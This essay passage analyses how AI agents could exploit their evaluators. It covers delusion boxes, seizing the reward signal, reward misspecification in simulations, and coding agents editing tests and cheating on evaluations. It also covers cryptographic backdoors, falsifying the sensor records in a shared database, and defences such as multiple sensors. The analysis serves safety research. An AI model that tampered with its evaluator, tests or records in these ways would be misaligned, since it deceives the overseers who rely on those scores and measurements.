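4. A planner chooses actions by their expected score, so it will use this control whenever nothing else scores better.

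A single tool can greatly reduce a planner's disadvantage. By the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the seven-jointed arm needed a change nearly 150 times as large as an input-space attacker's. A screen that fills the camera's view can control all 150,000 values, which reduces that factor to 1. A screen covering a hundredth of the picture would reduce it to about 10. The wrestling robots fit this pattern loosely, since adversaries won more often when they controlled 24 of the victim's inputs than when they controlled 15.

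An agent with a screen can show a camera any scene, but the lens, glare and sensor noise still degrade the picture. An agent that can write to the image file avoids that degradation too.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the limiting case. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and an agent's senses that the agent can program. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$ at time $t$, the agent receives

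$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $d_t$ is a program that the agent writes as part of its action. The box starts out passing everything through unchanged.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar{r}$ the average reward it expects if it has a box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar{r} + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

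$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches by the time it is 67% sure of the box, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure.

An agent that wants to reach a goal quickly needs much less confidence to use the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent earns 1 point when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that point. If the box can display success in 3 steps and real success takes 10, the agent will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%.

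An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use the box, to make them predictable. But an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it learns nothing about the world from a signal it programmed itself. How an agent uses control over its input therefore depends on its goal.

These idealised agents can consider every possible environment, which no real computer can do, and they have already explored enough to learn about the box, which they can use without penalty. Ring and Orseau then let the environment damage the agent's code. Under some simple conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent now behaves like one whose only goal is survival, since it gets full reward for as long as its code stays intact. The goal-seeking agent has a conflict because replacing its observations could keep it from noticing danger. It might look for a safe place before using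 the box, or pursue the real goal instead.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent could reach a similar position without anyone giving it a box. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the world. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has a reason to take control of the reward signal. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay by one of the three, estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from six assumptions behind this argument.

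One proposed remedy is to make the agent value states of the world as its own model represents them, rather than the observations it receives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this idea and accepts that it requires an accurate model. According to the paper, an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But the research on world models showed that a planner can also exploit small errors in a good model. The remedy also doesn't help if a separate reward model still scores camera images.

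### Finer control of simulated cars

The delusion box adds an all-powerful action in a single step. Pan et al. made a more modest change, giving simulated agents finer control over actions they already had. They also varied the agents' network size, training time and quality of observation. Across four simulations, they trained agents on nine flawed rewards and compared the results with the rewards the designers really wanted. The table shows what happened as the networks became 100 to 10,000 times larger.

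| Simulation | Flawed rewards | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Restrictions during an epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The Atari game Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Stopping can earn a higher reward even though the stopped car never completes its journey. Suppose 19 cars can travel at 30 metres a second if one car stays parked, but all 20 travel at 25 if it merges. The average speed is then 28.5 metres a second with the car parked and 25 with it merged.

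The larger networks' insulin treatment lowered the patient's medical risk but cost more overall. Pan et al. put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents more than one visit per 4,200 units or so.

The experiment on finer control covered only traffic and used a network of fixed size. It rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. Halving the step keeps every old action and adds new ones between them, as the argument assumes. With smaller steps, the flawed reward stayed roughly the same and the true reward fell, so the extra actions did harm without bringing the agent closer to the highest possible score. This supports the worry about richer action spaces, but it does not show the gap closing. None of the new actions gave the agent a new way to reach its evaluator's input.

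The results from Riverraid don't fit any simple rule about ability. Pan et al. rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents did exploit a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. With a different flawed reward, which underweighted smooth flying, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

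The sudden drops came with little warning. Pan et al. tried to detect bad policies by comparing each one's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Later work on language models suggests that honest alternatives matter as much as ability. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that moved from cheating to honest solutions during training and then back to cheating. On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but a weaker one still returned to cheating. In experiments that limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training step, cheating returned sooner under lower limits. Similarly, in the delusion-box formula, lowering the honest reward $\bar{r}$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the required confidence from 67% to 53%.

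The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, 2026). The news site CyberScoop reports that models' tendency to cheat was unrelated to their capability, and that the researchers suspected training methods instead. This weakens the case for extending Pan et al.'s trend to current models. Coding agents sometimes alter the tests that score them. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), the share of runs with some form of cheating ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

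### Counterfeit diamonds

An agent can also gain actions by leaving the place where it trained. Two people on an online forum discussed an agent that had learned to make diamonds. Its evaluator recognised diamonds in ordinary cases but would also accept certain counterfeits. The agent could make one kind of counterfeit during training, so people marked the results as failures and the evaluator learned to reject them. It could make another kind only after deployment, so nobody had been able to correct the evaluator's judgement of that kind.

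One participant expected the agent to find the new counterfeits, because they score as well as diamonds and are easier to make. Training might also preserve a habit of trying odd shortcuts. Suppose the agent stumbles on a flaw in its evaluator every 100 training steps, and people take 50 steps to correct each flaw. The habit earns extra reward until the correction takes effect. The correction then changes the evaluator, but nothing punishes the habit.

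The other participant saw no reason for the agent to think of counterfeits at all. Training had rewarded it for thoughts that led to diamonds, such as studying geology, and habits that earned reward steadily would displace one that earned it occasionally. An agent that knows its judgement is fallible would also avoid searching for plans that exploit its mistakes, much as a sensible person wouldn't pay someone to write the most convincing plan possible.

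They agreed that deployment can put new errors within the agent's reach, but disagreed about what the agent would search for. The experiment by Bukharin and colleagues gives the sceptic some support, because ordinary training on a reward model mostly missed errors that a policy trained to look for them found easily. But an agent may also come across a counterfeit without looking for one. If a cheaper way of growing diamonds sometimes produces stones that only look right, an agent could adopt it simply to cut costs. Similarly, the robot opened the wrong drawer without needing to know how its evaluator could fail.

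Continued correction would help if people could still recognise the counterfeits. The participant who expected trouble warned against updating the rest of the agent after deployment while leaving the evaluator fixed, because the agent would then keep learning from errors that nobody was correcting.

### Searching, building and fooling several sensors

A larger action space takes longer to search. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 10 steps has 10 billion possible plans. With 20 actions, it has about 10 trillion. If only one plan earns the top score, an agent that tries plans at random needs about a thousand times as many attempts to find it. New actions can therefore lower the highest score the agent finds, even though they cannot lower the highest score it could reach.

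Some tools make the search easier, however. An agent with a screen and a copy of the evaluator can compute a high-scoring picture and display it, without planning new arm movements for each picture. Even without a copy, it can test pictures quickly. The queries Han and colleagues used for each robot patch would take a physical arm months, but would take little more than two days on a screen that changed every second.

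Building a screen also takes time and materials. A cost is easy to add to Ring and Orseau's calculation. If using the box costs $c$ per step, the threshold becomes

$$P > \frac{1+c}{2-\bar{r}}$$

For an agent that expects 0.5 from honest work, a penalty of 0.2 raises the threshold from 67% to 80%. A penalty of 0.5 raises it to 100%, so the calculation gives the agent no reason to use the box, because the box could gain it at most 0.5.

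Most of the work a tool requires comes at the start, though. A screen that takes 100 hours to build and saves one hour per task makes up that time after 100 tasks. The work required therefore protects best against agents with short assignments or little concern for the distant future. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short-sightedness, or myopia, as one remedy.

Several sensors can make deception much harder. Suppose a warehouse checks a robot's packages with a camera, a scale and a scanner, and a badly packed one has a 10% chance of passing each check. If the errors are independent, only one bad package in 1,000 passes all three. A planner that tried 1,000 independent variations would have a 63% chance of at least one success, but someone would probably notice that many bad packages.

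Extra sensors can also make honest work easier than faking the result. A piece of glass could pass for a diamond in a photograph, but a counterfeit that must also match a diamond's weight, hardness and way of bending light may cost more than a real one. This is probably the best physical defence against an agent with many tools, because each new measurement adds a requirement that a picture alone cannot meet.

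But the sensors' readings usually end up in one place. If the camera, scale and scanner all write to the same database, an agent that can edit the database can falsify all three readings by changing one record. A designer who relies on separate sensors therefore also has to keep their records, and the program that combines them, out of the agent's reach.

### Errors that no practical search can find

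An agent may be able to produce an input but have no practical way to discover it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how to deliberately create errors triggered by such inputs. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the model's decision on any application by slightly altering a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

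One version uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. Someone without the key can submit any number of applications to both the original model and the altered one, but cannot feasibly find one on which they disagree. Seeing examples of altered applications doesn't help them make a new one. If the code were 256 bits long and only one value worked, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{77}$ tries.

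For certain simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also show how a company can hide a backdoor so that even inspectors with the complete network and its training data cannot feasibly tell whether it is there. The company follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers it uses. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions about which problems are hard.

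A loan applicant who can write anything on the form is an input-space attacker. Under the gap formula, the applicant can reach the highest score because some form would earn it, but nobody without the key can find that form. Because this obstacle is computational, it limits the danger from the input-space attacker and the planner equally and doesn't restore a difference between them.

These backdoors are also little evidence about how hard accidental errors are to find, since no key hides those errors. The altered model agrees with the original on every application an outsider can find, so it keeps the original's ordinary mistakes, and an applicant can look for those instead.

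Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the result further. An attacker who controls only the labels of some training examples cannot plant a trigger that is both effective and infeasible to learn. The trigger is effective only if training can teach the model to recognise it from labelled examples, and in that case a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn it too.

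Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret key was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when the key turned the trigger into a hard cryptographic problem. Kaneko's theorem does not cover an attacker who can write the model's weights directly or control the randomness of training.

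The theorem helps a defender more than a planner. It assumes that the defender has examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply representative examples. A planner that has never come across a trigger has no examples of one to learn from, so it may not find even a learnable trigger if the trigger is rare enough.

### Access to the evaluator and a reason to fool it

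An agent can find an evaluator's accidental errors more easily if it has more computing power and knows more about the evaluator. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI distinguishes agents that know only roughly how the evaluation works, agents that can send the evaluator inputs and see its answers, and agents that have its weights and source code. The computing power available might range from what the agent uses for ordinary thinking to a large cluster of machines. Keeping the evaluator secret is weak protection on its own, because people have often fooled models they could not inspect.

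FAR AI also distinguished between an agent's ability to exploit an evaluator and its incentive to do so. The table gives some of FAR AI's 2023 ratings, which FAR AI described as subjective.

| How developers use the evaluator or helper model | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train an agent on its scores | Medium | High | High |
| To train an agent to imitate people | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
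| As an imitator that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| To audit a finished agent | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The imitator has the best access because it knows its own weaknesses, but it has good reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail. An agent under audit usually cannot practise against the auditor. The ratings suggest that more access to an evaluator adds much less risk if nothing rewards the agent for misusing it, though an imitator's mistakes could still spread from one copy to the rest.

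FAR AI also estimated when researchers would make AI systems robust enough that nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transforms society, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it would never happen.

### Robots, software agents and much more capable agents

The claim that a robot can produce almost any input is false for most robots. A robot arm with a gripper has no printer or screen and cannot build one. The owner can keep such tools out of the workspace, mount the camera out of reach and add a touch sensor. The assumption that an upgraded robot keeps its old actions may also fail, because a heavier hand can slow the arm. But one reachable input that scores too highly is enough to mislead a robot, and an ordinary mistake such as opening the wrong drawer can produce one.

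The argument fits software agents much better. An agent that can edit its tests, logs or saved results can easily set part of its evaluator's input exactly, and try again if the first attempt fails. The barriers are usually file permissions or separate computers rather than physical limits. These barriers can be strong, but a single configuration mistake can remove one completely, whereas a robot arm's number of joints is fixed by its hardware. The large differences in cheating rates between models also suggest that training strongly affects whether an agent uses the access it has.

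A much more capable agent could build or buy tools, plan over years and run large searches, so limited resources and the difficulty of search would both protect the evaluator less. The agent might copy the evaluator and practise on the copy, or persuade someone to give it access to the records. Robust cryptography would still stop it from finding a well-hidden trigger, and any measurements it could not influence would still constrain it. But it would have more ways to influence measurements, and it could look for ordinary errors that cryptography does not hide. The argument is most plausible for such agents, but for them it also depends most on forecasts of what they will be able to do and whether they will want a high score more than the outcome the score is supposed to measure.
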